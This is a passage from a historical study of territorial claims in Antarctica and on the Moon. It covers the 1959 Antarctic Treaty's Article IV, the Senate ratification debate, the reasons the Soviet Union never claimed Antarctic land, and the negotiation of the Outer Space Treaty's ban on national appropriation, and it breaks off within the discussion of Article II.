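All eleven governments, including the Soviet Union, accepted. Their representatives held 60 confidential meetings in Washington before the conference, which opened on 15 October 1959 and ended with the signing of the treaty on 1 December. The Americans had meanwhile changed their minds about the United Nations. In March 1958 Cutler had thought it would be good propaganda to put the administration of Antarctica under the UN, but in NSC 5905/1, a further policy paper of 1959, officials preferred to keep Antarctica away from the UN for fear of "political maneuvering".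 Instead of the proposed joint administration, the treaty provides for regular consultative meetings of the parties.

Most of the claimants had turned down the American plan of 1948. According to Muntean, they agreed ten years later because the IGY had shown that rivals could work side by side in Antarctica, and because the United States had stopped asking them to merge their claims.

### Article IV

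The treaty deals with sovereignty in the two paragraphs of Article IV. The first rules out three interpretations of the treaty.

- **Existing claims.** By signing, a country does not renounce any right or claim that it has already asserted. This protects the seven claimants. Argentina, for example, can go on printing maps that show its sector as Argentine.
- **Bases of claim.** Nor does a country renounce or weaken any basis of claim that it may have, whether this comes from its own activities or those of its citizens. This protects the United States and the Soviet Union. It covers private acts such as Ellsworth's flights, but leaves open what they are worth in law.
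- **Recognition.** Signing does not affect a country's position on whether to recognise anyone else's claim or basis of claim. The United States can therefore sit down with Norway or Chile without accepting that either of them owns part of the continent.

Under the second paragraph, nothing that anyone does in Antarctica while the treaty is in force can be used to assert, support or deny a claim, or can create any right of sovereignty. No country may make a new claim or enlarge an old one during that time.

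The parties needed this paragraph of Article IV because title to territory depends on a continuous display of authority. Without it, each further year of running a station might have strengthened the owner's case for title. Every claimant would have had to match its neighbours' activity and protest against each foreign camp, in case its silence later counted as consent. Under Article IV, neither brings any legal gain. The Soviet station at Mirny, on land that Australia claims, gives Moscow no title however long it stays, and tolerating it does not weaken Australia's claim. Likewise, nothing the United States has done since the treaty came into force on 23 June 1961 can support an American claim.

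The ban on new claims affects the parties unevenly. The seven claimants keep their existing claims, although they cannot use them to keep others out. The United States and the Soviet Union keep only the right to make a claim one day, and they cannot exercise it while the treaty, which has no expiry date, is in force. Neither country has promised never to own land in Antarctica, so both still reserve their rights. But this reservation is much less usable than the one American diplomats had been repeating since 1934, because until 1961 the president could have announced a claim at any time.

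Muntean credits the treaty's central idea to Julio Escudero, the Chilean jurist behind the 1948 standstill proposal. Reynolds saw the beginnings of the treaty in that proposal. But the proposal and the treaty differ in ways that mattered to the United States and the Soviet Union.

| | Escudero's plan, 1948 | Article IV, 1959 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Makes a claim first | Makes no claim, keeps its basis of claim |
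| Soviet Union | Not a party | A party, with the same reservation |
| Recognition of claims | Mutual | Nobody has to recognise anything |
| Length of the standstill | Five to ten years | As long as the treaty is in force |

Escudero's plan would have required the United States to decide which land it wanted, a question its officials had failed to settle for twenty years. Article IV removed the need to decide. It also made Dulles's footnote unnecessary, because Britain, Argentina and Chile could each keep their claims to the Peninsula, so the treaty could cover everything south of 60°.

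### The Senate

In January 1958 Burke had asked how Congress might react to an international regime, and Murphy had answered that the executive branch's position would influence Congress to some degree. Opposition became public on 14 June 1960, when the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held a hearing on the treaty. The Press' *Antarctic Treaty* (1960), a New Zealand newspaper report, says that several members of Congress urged the government to put off ratification and claim territory instead. Senator Clair Engle, a California Democrat, wanted the country to claim 80 per cent of the continent. Representative John Pillion, a Republican, said that the Soviet Union had no legal basis for a claim and had set up Mirny without asking Australia. Senator Ernest Gruening of Alaska thought the Senate should at least wait until a new administration had reviewed the treaty.

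The opponents' best argument was that the treaty put the Soviet Union on an equal footing with the United States. According to *Bungled publicity* (2004), an article on the politics of the American position, many senators knew that Americans had explored more of Antarctica than all seven claimants together. Those seven had based their claims on grounds other than occupation, while the United States had held itself to Hughes's stricter rule. Now the United States was about to accept the same standing as the Soviet Union, whose historical case American officials considered "tenuous". Engle called the treaty a betrayal of American interests and a triumph for the Soviet Union, according to Myhre's *Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meetings*.

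The senators had a point about the stricter rule, but they overstated what the Soviet Union had gained. Article IV leaves each country's basis of claim as strong or as weak as it was before, so it did not make the two equal. The Soviets gained equal access and an equal vote. A claim was not an obvious remedy either. The unclaimed sector covers only a sixth of the circle around the Pole, so a claim to 80 per cent of Antarctica would have included land claimed by most friends of the United States. Pillion's proposal to proceed by "purchase, mutual recognition, and agreement" might have satisfied those friends, but it would not have removed the Soviet stations.

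The Press (1960) reported that the committee approved the treaty unanimously on 21 June. Papers Past's *Antarctic Treaty* (1960), a New Zealand editorial published the same day, recalled the humorist Will Rogers's remark that the United States had never lost a war or won a conference, and suggested that the remark might prove true again if the treaty's opponents succeeded.

They tried to delay the treaty on 10 August, when Engle moved to postpone further consideration until 25 January 1961, five days after the next president was due to take office. The motion failed by 56 votes to 29, according to Voteview's *86th Congress > Senate > Vote 389*. The Senate then approved the treaty by 66 votes to 21, eight more than the 58 needed for a two-thirds majority of those voting. The United States ratified it on 18 August, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

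### Muntean and Moore on the decision

Muntean sees the 1958 choice as a considered judgement of national interest. In his account, Eisenhower led a long series of reviews and concluded that the United States would achieve more in an Antarctica without active sovereignty than in a divided one. Jason Kendall Moore, the historian who wrote *A ‘sort’ of self-denial*, argues that officials wanted a claim, could not bring themselves to make one, and finally turned their "policy-making paralysis" into a treaty. He grants that the treaty was expedient enough to win the necessary signatures.

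The minutes are good evidence for testing these readings because the men in these meetings were speaking in secret and had little reason to disguise their motives. Dobransky (2014), in *The Return of Antarctica and the Origins and Future of Potential Conflict*, suggests that officials may also have spoken more frankly about Antarctica because the matter did not seem urgent.

Moore is right about what these officials wanted. Dulles admitted that he had favoured a wide claim, the Chiefs still did, and Quarles wanted one kept ready. But officials were also indecisive. On 24 January Burke offered to have the Chiefs describe the areas to claim, Twining suggested that lawyers should do it, and Murphy observed that the State Department's lawyers seemed content to reserve rights to large areas without naming any. In March Dulles told the Council that talks with other governments had been vague because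 the United States lacked a fixed position.

By then, however, the Council had a definite alternative. The Chiefs had asked it to claim the unclaimed sector and more, as soon as possible, and Dulles gave reasons for refusing. The Council had postponed the question in 1956 and 1957, and a paralysed government would presumably have done so again. Instead, in March 1958, the Council chose a policy that the armed services opposed. It did leave ownership open, as Moore says, but most of the reasons in the minutes concern Soviet bases and quarrels with allies, and only a few concern the difficulty of drawing a map.

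This supports Muntean's view that the officials were weighing national interests, but not his further claim that they were reaffirming Hughes's policy. In the records of the three meetings, nobody mentions Hughes or argues that a country cannot own land it cannot settle. This is also a problem for Moore, who sees that doctrine as a trap. Norms did not restrain the officials either, apart from a concern with propaganda, which Burke and Cutler used to argue opposite sides.

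The decision rested on more than fear of provoking a rival. The Joint Chiefs and the State Department both believed that the Soviets were in Antarctica to stay, but they disagreed about how to respond. The Chiefs thought the United States should claim land before Moscow did. Dulles and Daniels thought a claim had become pointless because it could not achieve their main aim, which was to keep the Soviets out. Eisenhower sided with Dulles and Daniels. His question to Burke suggests that he did so because he saw no way to enforce a claim against the Soviet Union without fighting.

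### What the reserved right has been worth since

When the treaty took effect, President Kennedy declared that the United States still reserved its rights throughout Antarctica. In 1982 President Reagan ordered year-round occupation of the South Pole and two coastal stations, and the White House said in a 1996 report that this presence "protects the U.S. position on sovereignty".

The stations cannot add to an American claim in law, because Article IV rules that out. Their value is practical. As long as Americans live at the South Pole, where the sectors meet, no claimant can treat it as its own. Active countries also have the most influence in the treaty meetings, and the United States has by far the largest operation. Muntean gives it 1,399 beds in 2017, against 601 for Argentina and 335 for Russia. But the stations are in the wrong places for preparing a claim, since neither of the two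 on the coast, McMurdo and Palmer, is in the unclaimed sector, where the United States would meet the least resistance.

The economic value of a claim has fallen too. In 1991 the treaty parties agreed on a protocol that bans all mineral activity except research. The United States was the last to accept it. President George H. W. Bush's administration had wanted the ban to expire eventually, much as Eisenhower had wanted to keep the option of a claim. It settled for a ban that has no end date but becomes easier to amend after 50 years.

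In May 2024 the White House issued National Security Memorandum 23, the latest full statement of Antarctic policy in Muntean's history. It commits the United States to working through the treaty system, keeping the region peaceful, protecting its environment and doing science there, and it rejects other countries' sovereignty claims. Writing in April 2025, Muntean did not expect Antarctica to feature heavily in President Trump's second term. He did see strains in the treaty system, where Russia has blocked fishing limits and both Russia and China have refused to agree to new marine protected areas.

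At a conference in Washington in September 2023, John Negroponte, a former deputy secretary of state, asked what would happen if a future president claimed part of Antarctica. He was thinking of Trump's offer to buy Greenland. The officials on the panel avoided the question, so Muntean later tried to answer it. Muntean had been the State Department's senior adviser on Antarctica until that July, so he is defending a policy he helped run, but his argument rests mostly on practical points that others can check.

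To claim territory, the United States would first have to leave the treaty. Existing claimants would then be free to enforce their claims, and countries such as China might make their own. Washington would have to choose which allies to offend, as in 1958, and would lose its guaranteed access to whatever it did not claim. Muntean thinks it would spend more "to obtain fewer rights". It would also have to take possession of the land by removing the foreign stations there or charging them rent. It has too few icebreakers for this, and its own stations already have problems. American ships and aircraft reach Antarctica through Chile and New Zealand, and two of the other three gateway ports are in Argentina and Australia. All four countries are claimants. The remaining port is Cape Town, and Muntean expects that South Africa would oppose an American claim too.

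## Why the Soviet Union made no Antarctic claim

The Soviet Union stayed in Antarctica after 1958, as Eisenhower's officials had expected, and kept adding stations, but it never claimed any land. Its demands are on record, but its reasons for not claiming land must mostly be inferred from evidence thinner than the American minutes. That evidence consists mainly of public notes and statements, articles by Soviet lawyers, the work of two historians in Russian archives, and American intelligence estimates.

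### Protest and memorandum, 1939 to 1950

The Soviet government sent Norway a note on 27 January 1939, thirteen days after the Norwegian decree on Dronning Maud Land. Kirwan (1950), in the Spectator article *Russia and Antarctica*, took it as a protest against that decree, but the CIA's *Summary of Soviet Activities in Antarctica* (1963) describes it as a protest against Norway's claim to Peter I Island, first made in 1931. Both may be right. The decree probably prompted the note, and Peter I Island gave Moscow its strongest grounds for protest, because Bellingshausen had found and named it in 1821.

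The Soviet government next took a public interest in the question after the American offer of August 1948 to the seven claimants. On 10 February 1949 the Soviet Union's Geographical Society met in Leningrad and asked the government "to inform foreign states concerning the Soviet rights and interests in the Antarctic". According to the news agency Tass, the geographers insisted that Russia had "never renounced her Antarctic rights". Kirwan (1949), in an earlier article also called *Russia and Antarctica*, doubted that the geographers had acted independently of the government, since the Soviet press and radio gave the meeting such prominence. Soviet lawyers later treated the resolution as the direct forerunner of the government's own statement, according to *Soviet Attitude Towards the Acquisition of Territorial Sovereignty in the Antarctic* (1956), an American study of their writings.

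That statement was a memorandum of 7 June 1950 to the United States and six of the claimants. Chile did not receive it, perhaps, Kirwan guessed, because its claim conflicted with Argentina's. The translation in *The Soviet Memorandum on the Antarctic, 1950* (1950) is short enough to check against later summaries. The Soviet government demanded a part in any decision on the "regime" for Antarctica and gave three grounds:

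- Bellingshausen and his second-in-command, Mikhail Lazarev, had been the first to reach the continent's shores and had sailed around it.
- Antarctic waters supplied nine-tenths of the world's whale catch, and Soviet whalers regularly worked there.
- Weather stations in the Antarctic could provide observations that also mattered to the northern hemisphere.

The Soviet Union then declared that it could not recognise as legal any decision made without its participation, and offered to consider other governments' proposals on the procedure and the regime.

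In this memorandum the Soviet government made no claim and named no sector or coast as Russian. The only thing it refused to recognise was a future settlement made without it. It did not reject the seven existing claims or use a formula like the American one reserving all rights, so it stopped short of the position that the CIA later read into the Soviet notes. It cited the "outstanding services of Russian navigators" rather than the rights that the geographers had spoken of. The memorandum may imply a reservation of rights, but its actual demand was to take part in the settlement.

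Foreigners explained the memorandum in different ways. Kirwan called it "trouble-making", meant to irritate Western governments that already disagreed about Antarctica. The New Zealand press reported that American officials attributed it largely to prestige. Neither had any inside information. The simplest explanation is in the memorandum itself, which opens with a complaint about the American negotiations with the other seven governments.

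The Soviet lawyer B. V. Kostritsin wrote about the "regime" of Antarctica in a law journal in 1951, and another, S. V. Molodtsov, published a book on its legal status in 1954. Molodtsov discussed joint ownership by more than two states, an idea he credited to the French jurist Paul Fauchille. Another writer, S. Mikhailov, had called the existing contest an "imperialist struggle" in 1949. Such writing by its own experts would have made it awkward for the Soviet government to claim a sector.

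### Bellingshausen as a basis of claim

Bellingshausen sailed around the Antarctic between 1819 and 1821 on the orders of Tsar Alexander I, filling many of the gaps James Cook had left fifty years earlier. Kirwan, who ranked him among the great polar explorers, accepted that he came within sight of the continent twice, in January and February 1820, off what is now Dronning Maud Land. But Bellingshausen did not recognise what he saw as land and never said he had discovered a continent. Kirwan thought him "far too accurate and careful an observer" to make such a claim.

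He was more confident a year later. In January 1821 he found Peter I Island and then a coast that he named after the tsar. He called it land "because its southern extent disappeared beyond the range of our vision". Alexander Land later turned out to be a large island, separated from the mainland by a narrow, ice-covered sound.

Until the spring of 1949, Soviet writers treated the sighting of that coast in January 1821 as the discovery of Antarctica. On 31 March 1949, seven weeks after the Geographical Society's resolution, Professor A. I. Andreyev of the Academy of Sciences told Tass that it had "now been established" that the discovery took place in January 1820. The earlier date mattered because two British seamen, Edward Bransfield and William Smith, had seen the northern tip of the Antarctic Peninsula early in 1820, so Russia could not have come first if its discovery dated from 1821.

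According to a draft CIA paper of November 1958, the Soviet whaling fleet had also approached the coast in the 1947–48 season at the two points where the expedition was supposed to have discovered the continent, to check that what Lazarev had seen could have been part of the continental ice. Searchers in the archives of Kazan University had found new written evidence, the diary of I. M. Simonov, the expedition's only scientist, in twenty-five notebooks. Kirwan could not say whether the diary strengthened the Russian case, because nobody outside the Soviet Union had seen it.

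Even if Bellingshausen had recognized what he saw, a Russian claim would have rested only on discovery, which carries little weight in law. Kirwan's strongest point was that Russia had done nothing to maintain such rights for more than a century. The Revolution did not necessarily end them, since *Soviet Attitude* notes that a state normally keeps its title to property when its government changes.

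The Soviet Union's historical and practical cases also supported claims to different parts of the continent. Bellingshausen's sightings of 1820 were in the sector that Norway claimed, and Alexander Land was in Britain's, but the Soviet Union built its first stations in Australia's.

### Stations from 1956

In Rome in October 1954, Soviet delegates told the organisers of the International Geophysical Year (IGY) that they hoped to send an expedition to the Antarctic. The organisers had just asked for as many countries as possible to take part, and for stations in neglected places such as the Knox Coast, in the Australian sector. *Aspects of the Soviet IGY* (Bulkeley, 2008), a history based on Russian and other archives, describes how the Soviet announcement alarmed officials in Washington, who had long hoped to keep the Soviet Union off the continent.

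Lloyd Berkner, the American who ran the Antarctic planning, tried to fill the gaps before the Soviets could formally announce an expedition. In February 1955 he asked for a meeting in Paris that would include only the eight countries with announced plans. But Georges Laclavère, the French official who had to convene it, was away in Assam and did not see the full proposal until April. By then the Soviet Academy of Sciences had joined his organisation, and he had to consider his future dealings with it. In June he sent the Soviets the details.

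The Soviets replied by offering to build a station either on the Knox Coast or in Princess Astrid Land, in Norway's sector. Before the Soviet delegate, Vladimir Belousov, arrived at the July meeting, the Americans had promised a station on the Knox Coast and the Norwegians had promised one in Princess Astrid Land. Belousov still proposed the Knox Coast, also asked for the South Pole, and reluctantly accepted sites in the interior. Bulkeley points out that the Knox Coast was ideal for measurements to be paired with those from Soviet Arctic stations. Moscow therefore had a scientific reason to build on land that Australia claimed, so its choice of sites is weak evidence that it wanted the land.

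The first Soviet expedition reached the coast in January 1956 and raised the flag over Mirny on 13 February. Australia had hastily issued an invitation when it heard of the Soviet plans, but the Soviets ignored it. Phillip Law, the Australian expedition leader, had hoped to arrive first so that he could "welcome" the Russians to Australian territory, but they were already building when he got there.

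The inland stations were much harder to set up. Tractors hauled sledges of freight to heights above 3,500 metres, and fuel was always short. In 1956 and 1957 some parties had to stop early and build stations in unplanned places, including Vostok 1, where the temperature fell to −80°C. The second expedition opened the permanent Vostok station, near the South Geomagnetic Pole, on 16 December 1957, and the third opened Sovetskaya two months later. In December 1958 another tractor train reached the Pole of Inaccessibility, the point farthest from any coast, and its crew ran a station there for twelve days.

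All the stations the Soviet Union had built by February 1958 were in the Australian sector. According to *Red Antarctic* (Gan 2009), a thesis based on Russian and Australian archives, the Soviets intended to stay from the day they landed.

### The reply to the American invitation

In a note of 2 June 1958, Moscow accepted Eisenhower's invitation to a conference and reserved its rights in Antarctica, which it had not expressly done in the memorandum of 1950. It also tried to widen the conference. *Note by Foreign Secretary Subimal Dutt to Prime Minister Nehru* (Dutt, 1958) records that in mid-June the Soviet government informally asked India what it would think of a Soviet proposal to invite India as well. Dutt advised Nehru that India need not seem anxious to attend and should take the question to the United Nations instead.

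Later that month the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, answered questions from the editor of the Melbourne Herald, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Khrushchev on Antarctica*. The editor asked whether the Soviet request to stay on after the IGY threatened Australia's sovereignty. Khrushchev replied that the Soviet Union had "never made any such request to anyone" and had only supported an American proposal to prolong the research. He then repeated, in almost the same words, the 1950 argument that all interested countries should take part in deciding who had jurisdiction. By denying the request, he avoided suggesting that the Soviet Union needed Australia's permission, but he did not claim any of the Australian sector.

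The treaty of 1959 gave the Soviet Union the seat it had demanded, and Article IV protected the rights it had reserved.

### Six explanations

The Soviet Union came late to Antarctica. Its whalers first went south in 1946 and its scientists built their first station there in 1956, by which time seven countries had claimed five-sixths of the circle around the Pole. This late arrival helps explain why Moscow claimed nothing before the Second World War. It explains less about the 1950s, because one sector was still unclaimed and Soviet expeditions ignored the other countries' claims. The United States had also waited, yet it was planning a claim in 1957.

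The weakness of the historical title fits the careful wording of the 1950 memorandum. A government with doubts about Bellingshausen could use him to ask for a seat in negotiations over Antarctica without proving in court what he had seen. This is an inference, since no available Soviet document shows an official reasoning this way. By 1958 Moscow no longer depended on Bellingshausen. The CIA thought that recent Soviet exploration and settlement had laid a foundation for a claim, except in the unclaimed sector, where the Soviet Union had neither discovered nor occupied anything. A claim there would have overlapped with no other country's, but it would have had the least support.

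A third possibility is that a claim to one part of Antarctica would have weakened the Soviet position everywhere else. The CIA thought Moscow probably saw the most advantage in making no claim and reserving its rights everywhere, because its operations "would not be circumscribed by its own actions". This is a good argument, but it comes from American analysts. They also expected that if the Soviets ever did make a claim, they would reserve their rights in all other areas, so a claim need not have conceded anything in law. In practice, though, the Soviet Union would have found it harder to ignore Australia's boundary once it had drawn its own.

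Soviet behaviour in the region is consistent with keeping open the option of making a claim. In the 1957–58 season, the Soviet whaling fleet landed parties on two of the South Sandwich Islands and on most of the Balleny Islands, which lie off the sector New Zealand claimed. The parties put up metal stakes or signs to record the landings. Such markers have little scientific use, but a government could later cite them to support a claim.

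Fear of exclusion is the best documented Soviet motive. The resolution of 1949 and the memorandum of 1950 both responded to the American plan for eight countries, and Bulkeley's account of the Paris meeting shows that the fear was justified. Gan concludes that the attempt to leave the Soviets out made them more determined to get a foothold. But the fear of exclusion explains why they went to Antarctica and demanded a voice there better than why they made no claim. A country afraid of exclusion could just as well have claimed land to get in, as the American plan of 1948 required the United States itself to do.

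Moscow argued for a role in Antarctica by appealing to the rights of "all interested countries", and the CIA expected this to win support in Asia and Africa, particularly from India. A Soviet claim would have undermined that appeal by making the Soviet Union an eighth claimant.

Whaling and science gave the Soviet Union reasons to be in the Antarctic but few reasons to own any of it. By 1963 it had four whaling fleets with more than 70 vessels, all working at sea. Norway had claimed Dronning Maud Land because it feared that others would shut its whalers out, but nobody was likely to turn back the Soviet fleets by force. The CIA's *Antarctic Exploration and Research by the Soviets* (1955) reports that the whalers had taken a research vessel with them every season since 1947, long before the country had a station on land. Soviet scientists wanted observations from all over the continent, so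 title to one sector would have added nothing to their work and might have started a dispute with Australia.

The last explanation is that Moscow gained from American restraint. While the United States claimed nothing, no American boundary restricted Soviet expeditions, and Moscow could pose as a great power without territorial ambitions. If the United States had made a claim, the CIA expected Soviet propaganda to present it as American imperialism. CIA analysts thought a Soviet counterclaim was possible in that case, but that Moscow would probably still avoid any specific claim. The United States never made a claim, so this prediction was never tested.

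Of the six explanations, the wish to work anywhere on the continent best accounts for why the Soviet Union made no claim. The fear of exclusion best accounts for its stations and protests, and is the only one of the two based on what the Soviets themselves wrote. Money may also have mattered. Bulkeley reports that by 1958 Soviet spending on the IGY was approaching twice its original budget, but he does not connect this to territorial claims.

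### What American officials feared

In January 1958, Admiral Burke expected the Soviet Union to make a claim in Antarctica. The following month, the CIA estimated that a claim was unlikely, and naval intelligence approved the estimate. The Soviet Union did not make a claim.

By November, officials in Washington had other worries. A draft CIA paper predicted that the Soviet network would grow to eight or nine stations and outshine the American one. It warned that whaling ships might one day carry satellites or even missiles. It also noted that an unfounded report of a Soviet submarine base had caused great anxiety in Australia. Four of the concerns in the paper can be compared with what the agency found in January 1963.

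| Concern in November 1958 | Position in January 1963 |
|---|---|
| A Soviet station in the unclaimed sector would challenge American rights there | None of the four stations staffed all year was in that sector |
| Poland would give the Soviet bloc a second voice | The Poles had occupied a station for one week in 1959 and not returned |
| The Soviets might launch satellites from Antarctica | They had fired 22 research rockets from ships in southern waters |
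| They planned to use atomic energy at polar stations | They had taken no action |

By then the Soviet Union had built eleven fixed stations but had closed or stopped using most of them. The CIA concluded that the Soviets mainly wanted scientific knowledge, including knowledge of military value, and that they also wanted prestige. They operated openly in Antarctica, though their Arctic operations were secret. They had earlier refused to share many of their new charts and gravity measurements, which gave the Americans some grounds for suspicion, but the larger fears of 1958 had not come true.

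Russian files show that some Soviet leaders wanted to do less in Antarctica. Gan (2009), in *Soviet Antarctic plans after the International Geophysical Year*, describes how the government tried to cut Antarctic research in the last months of the IGY, while it was reconsidering its policy in response to proposals for international cooperation. Aleksei Kosygin, a deputy head of the government, represented the political side. Mikhail Somov, the deputy director of the Arctic and Antarctic institute, managed to soften the cuts, partly because both men cared about national prestige. American analysts were preparing for a larger Soviet programme at the time, but the attempt to cut research fits poorly with a plan to take territory.

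### Russia's present position

The Soviet Union continued to protect its reserved rights after it signed the treaty. In July 1978, the treaty parties met in Buenos Aires to negotiate a convention on Antarctic marine life. The *Proposal Submitted by the Delegation of the United Soviet Socialist Republics* (1978) included a clause under which no party would renounce any claim, or any basis of claim, to jurisdiction in the waters the convention covered. By then the Soviet Union had kept people on the continent for 22 years without making a claim.

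Russia has inherited this position. Davis (2021), in *Resurgent geopolitics in Antarctica*, a paper for the Australian parliament, writes that both Russia and the United States reserve a right to claim the whole continent. Telyashev (2026), in *США и Россия едины в своей позиции по Антарктиде*, reports that in September 2026 the Russian journalist Sergei Brilyov called the two countries' refusal to recognise any Antarctic claim one of the few points on which they fully agree. His description matches the policy of both countries since the 1950s, though he was not speaking for the government.

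Russia's official actions in 2026 have concerned Antarctic operations more than legal title to territory. The Russian Government's *Распоряжение от 7 марта 2026 г. № 446-р* (2026), an order of 7 March, approved a plan for supporting the country's Antarctic expedition from 2026 to 2028. The plan commits Russia to staying but contains no new statement of its rights there. Russia has ten stations, five of them open all year, according to *La Antártida, el continente en donde rige la igualdad*, an opinion piece in the Argentine newspaper *Perfil*. The piece still credits Bellingshausen with discovering the continent on 28 January 1820.

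The unclaimed sector is in dispute again. In a report to the treaty meeting that ended in Hiroshima on 21 May 2026, Russia disclosed marine geophysical work from its 2024–25 season. *Drunk Bond villain, no passport* (2026), an investigation by the South African newspaper Daily Maverick, places this work off the unclaimed sector and alleges that the ship was secretly prospecting for oil and gas, which the treaty's environmental protocol forbids. The newspaper also suspects the crew of faking the ship's position, since tracking data put it in the Baltic at the time. Russia presented the work as scientific research. Whatever its purpose, a survey cannot strengthen a Russian claim while Article IV is in force, though it could show Moscow what a claim might be worth if the treaty lapsed.

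## How both superpowers renounced the Moon before reaching it

### Luna 2

On 13 September 1959, a month before the Antarctic conference opened in Washington, the Soviet probe Luna 2 hit the Moon and became the first spacecraft to reach another celestial body. According to NASA, it carried Soviet emblems in two metal spheres. Khrushchev visited the United States a few days later and gave Eisenhower a replica of one of them.

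People immediately asked whether the Soviet Union now had a claim to the Moon. The Canberra Times (2019) recalled sixty years later that Senator Mike Mansfield, a leading Democrat, had conceded with some qualification that it technically did. Herbert Krueger, who headed a research institute for international law in Hamburg, thought a symbolic act was not enough. He said the claimant "must have been there and also be able to continue to control there". This was close to the test of "actual settlement" that Hughes had applied to Antarctica in 1924.

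Alexander Topchiev, vice-president of the Academy of Sciences, gave the Soviet answer on 14 September. He told a televised news conference that the Soviet Union would make no territorial claim on the basis of the flight, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *No Soviet Claims To Moon*. Time reports that Khrushchev liked to joke that the Soviet pennant had been waiting a long time for an American one and was "starting to become lonesome", which was a boast about arriving first rather than a claim of ownership.

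A scientist at a news conference cannot bind his government, so Topchiev's statement was not a renunciation. It also gave up very little, because a crashed probe was an even weaker basis for a claim than Bellingshausen's voyage. But the Soviet Union disclaimed the Moon when it was the only country to have reached it, so fear of losing the race cannot fully explain its restraint.

### From a speech to a declaration, 1960 to 1963

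Lawyers had already begun to argue against claims in space. In 1959 the American Bar Association resolved that celestial bodies "should not be subject to exclusive appropriation". *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty* (Dembling and Arons, 1967), an account by two NASA lawyers, reports that a temporary UN committee on outer space warned in 1959 that exclusive claims could cause serious problems. But the committee saw no urgency, because it did not expect anyone to settle or mine the Moon soon.

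American officials were in no hurry to write rules either. No government had objected when Sputnik or later satellites passed over its territory, and Loftus Becker, the State Department's counsel, thought that trying to turn this practice into a code too quickly would invite conflict (Stephen Buono, *The Province of All Mankind*, 2025).

Eisenhower took the opposite view at the United Nations on 22 September 1960, five weeks after the United States had ratified the Antarctic Treaty. In his *Address Before the 15th General Assembly of the United Nations* (Eisenhower, 1960), he recalled that countries had just declared Antarctica "off limits" to military preparations and proposed extending the principle to space. He wanted governments to agree that no country could appropriate a celestial body by claiming sovereignty, and that none would engage in warlike activities there or put weapons of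 mass destruction into orbit. He also wanted a programme of scientific cooperation.

Eisenhower argued for an early agreement because national "vested interests have not yet been developed in space" and the barriers to agreement were "lower than they will ever be again". He reminded the delegates that in 1946 the Soviet Union had rejected an American plan for the international control of atomic energy. In January 1956, when little was known about Antarctica's resources, he had preserved every possible American claim there. Nobody knew what the Moon was worth either, but this time he saw the lack of established interests as a chance for every country to give up its claims together.

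The General Assembly took up the idea in Resolution 1721 of 20 December 1961, which began as an American draft. It recommended to states the principle that outer space and celestial bodies are free for all to explore and use and are "not subject to national appropriation". Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador, compared this to the freedom of the seas. On 13 December 1963 the Assembly unanimously adopted a longer declaration, Resolution 1962, which added that states could not appropriate space by using or occupying it.

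Neither resolution was binding. Dembling and Arons considered the 1963 declaration evidence of customary law, which grows out of what states do and accept as obligatory. Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee was more sceptical. He pointed out that international law works only as far as countries accept it, through treaties or long practice, and by 1963 states had done very little on the Moon.

### The negotiation of 1966

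In December 1965 Arthur Goldberg, Stevenson's successor, told the General Assembly that a treaty on the Moon would become necessary within a few years. Less than two months later the Soviet probe Luna 9 made the first soft landing on the Moon and sent back pictures of the surface. The American Surveyor 1 followed a few months later. Buono writes that lawyers in the State Department and on the UN space committee now worried that astronauts might land before governments had agreed to ban claims.

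President Lyndon Johnson proposed a treaty on 7 May 1966. In *Statement by the President on the Need for a Treaty Governing Exploration*, Johnson (1966) said, "No country should be permitted to advance a claim of sovereignty," and added, "We should not lose time." On 11 May Goldberg gave the Soviet representative at the UN a written twelve-point outline whose second point banned claims of sovereignty. By the end of the month the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had also asked the General Assembly to discuss a treaty, and both governments submitted drafts on 16 June.

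The two drafts were very similar. Goldberg later recalled that the two sides were in 80 per cent agreement when talks opened in Geneva on 12 July. Both drafts borrowed from the Antarctic Treaty and the UN resolutions, sometimes word for word, and both prohibited national appropriation. The American text, in the United Nations' *Draft Treaty Governing the Exploration of the Moon and Other Celestial Bodies* (1966), covered only celestial bodies, while the Soviet one covered all of outer space. The Americans soon accepted the wider scope because it did not interfere with their plans.

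Two other disagreements had stalled the talks by early August, one of them over inspection. The Americans wanted every station on the Moon to be open "at all times" to other countries working there. The Soviets would allow visits only "on a basis of reciprocity", and the Americans feared that Moscow might refuse all visits by making none itself.

The other was about satellite-tracking stations on Earth. The Soviets wanted any country that let one party build such a station to offer the same to all parties. Gromyko feared that American allies would shut Soviet engineers out. Secretary of State Dean Rusk answered that the United States could not compel other countries to open their territory, and warned that on the Soviet terms the two superpowers might be the only signatories. Brazil, Mexico, Japan and Australia, which all had tracking agreements with Washington, also objected.

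In the autumn, the Soviet Union dropped its demand for equal access to tracking stations, and in exchange the United States accepted reciprocity and advance notice for visits on the Moon. In Buono's account, nobody argued over whether a state should be able to own lunar territory. According to the State Department, the legal problems that Goldberg still listed on 30 November did not include ownership either, though one concerned the rules for "non-prohibited uses" of celestial bodies.

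Poorer countries worried more about who would benefit from space. UN membership had grown from 82 in 1958 to more than 120, mostly through decolonisation, and many new members feared that the rich countries would divide up space as they had divided Africa. Brazil succeeded in moving a phrase about the benefit of all peoples from the preamble of the Soviet draft into the operative text. Liberia's president, William Tubman, went further and called for a halt to space exploration for up to ten years.

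The General Assembly endorsed the Outer Space Treaty unanimously on 19 December 1966. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it in Washington on 27 January 1967, and the US Senate approved it by 88 votes to 0 on 25 April. The Senate had approved the Antarctic Treaty by 66 votes to 21.

The senators of 1967 still distrusted Moscow. Strom Thurmond of South Carolina said the treaty was a "scrap of paper" to the Soviet Union. But the questions Buono reports from the hearings were about bombs, satellites and inspections, not about giving up land. In 1960 the opponents could point to decades of American exploration in Antarctica that the country might be throwing away, whereas no American had been to the Moon by April 1967.

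### Article II

Eisenhower had proposed banning only claims of sovereignty over celestial bodies. By 1967 the ban covered more places and more ways of acquiring them.

| Text | What no state may appropriate | Means ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Eisenhower's proposal, 1960 | Celestial bodies | Claims of sovereignty |
| Resolution 1721, 1961 | Outer space and celestial bodies | None named |
| Resolution 1962, 1963 | Outer space and celestial bodies | Claim of sovereignty, use, occupation, any other means |
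| American draft, 1966 | Celestial bodies | The same |
| Article II, 1967 | Outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies | The same |

Article II is a single sentence, and each of its phrases closes off a way of gaining territory.

- **"Outer space, including the moon and other celestial bodies".** The ban applies to empty space and orbits as well as to solid ground. A country therefore cannot claim the space above its own territory, as it can the air.
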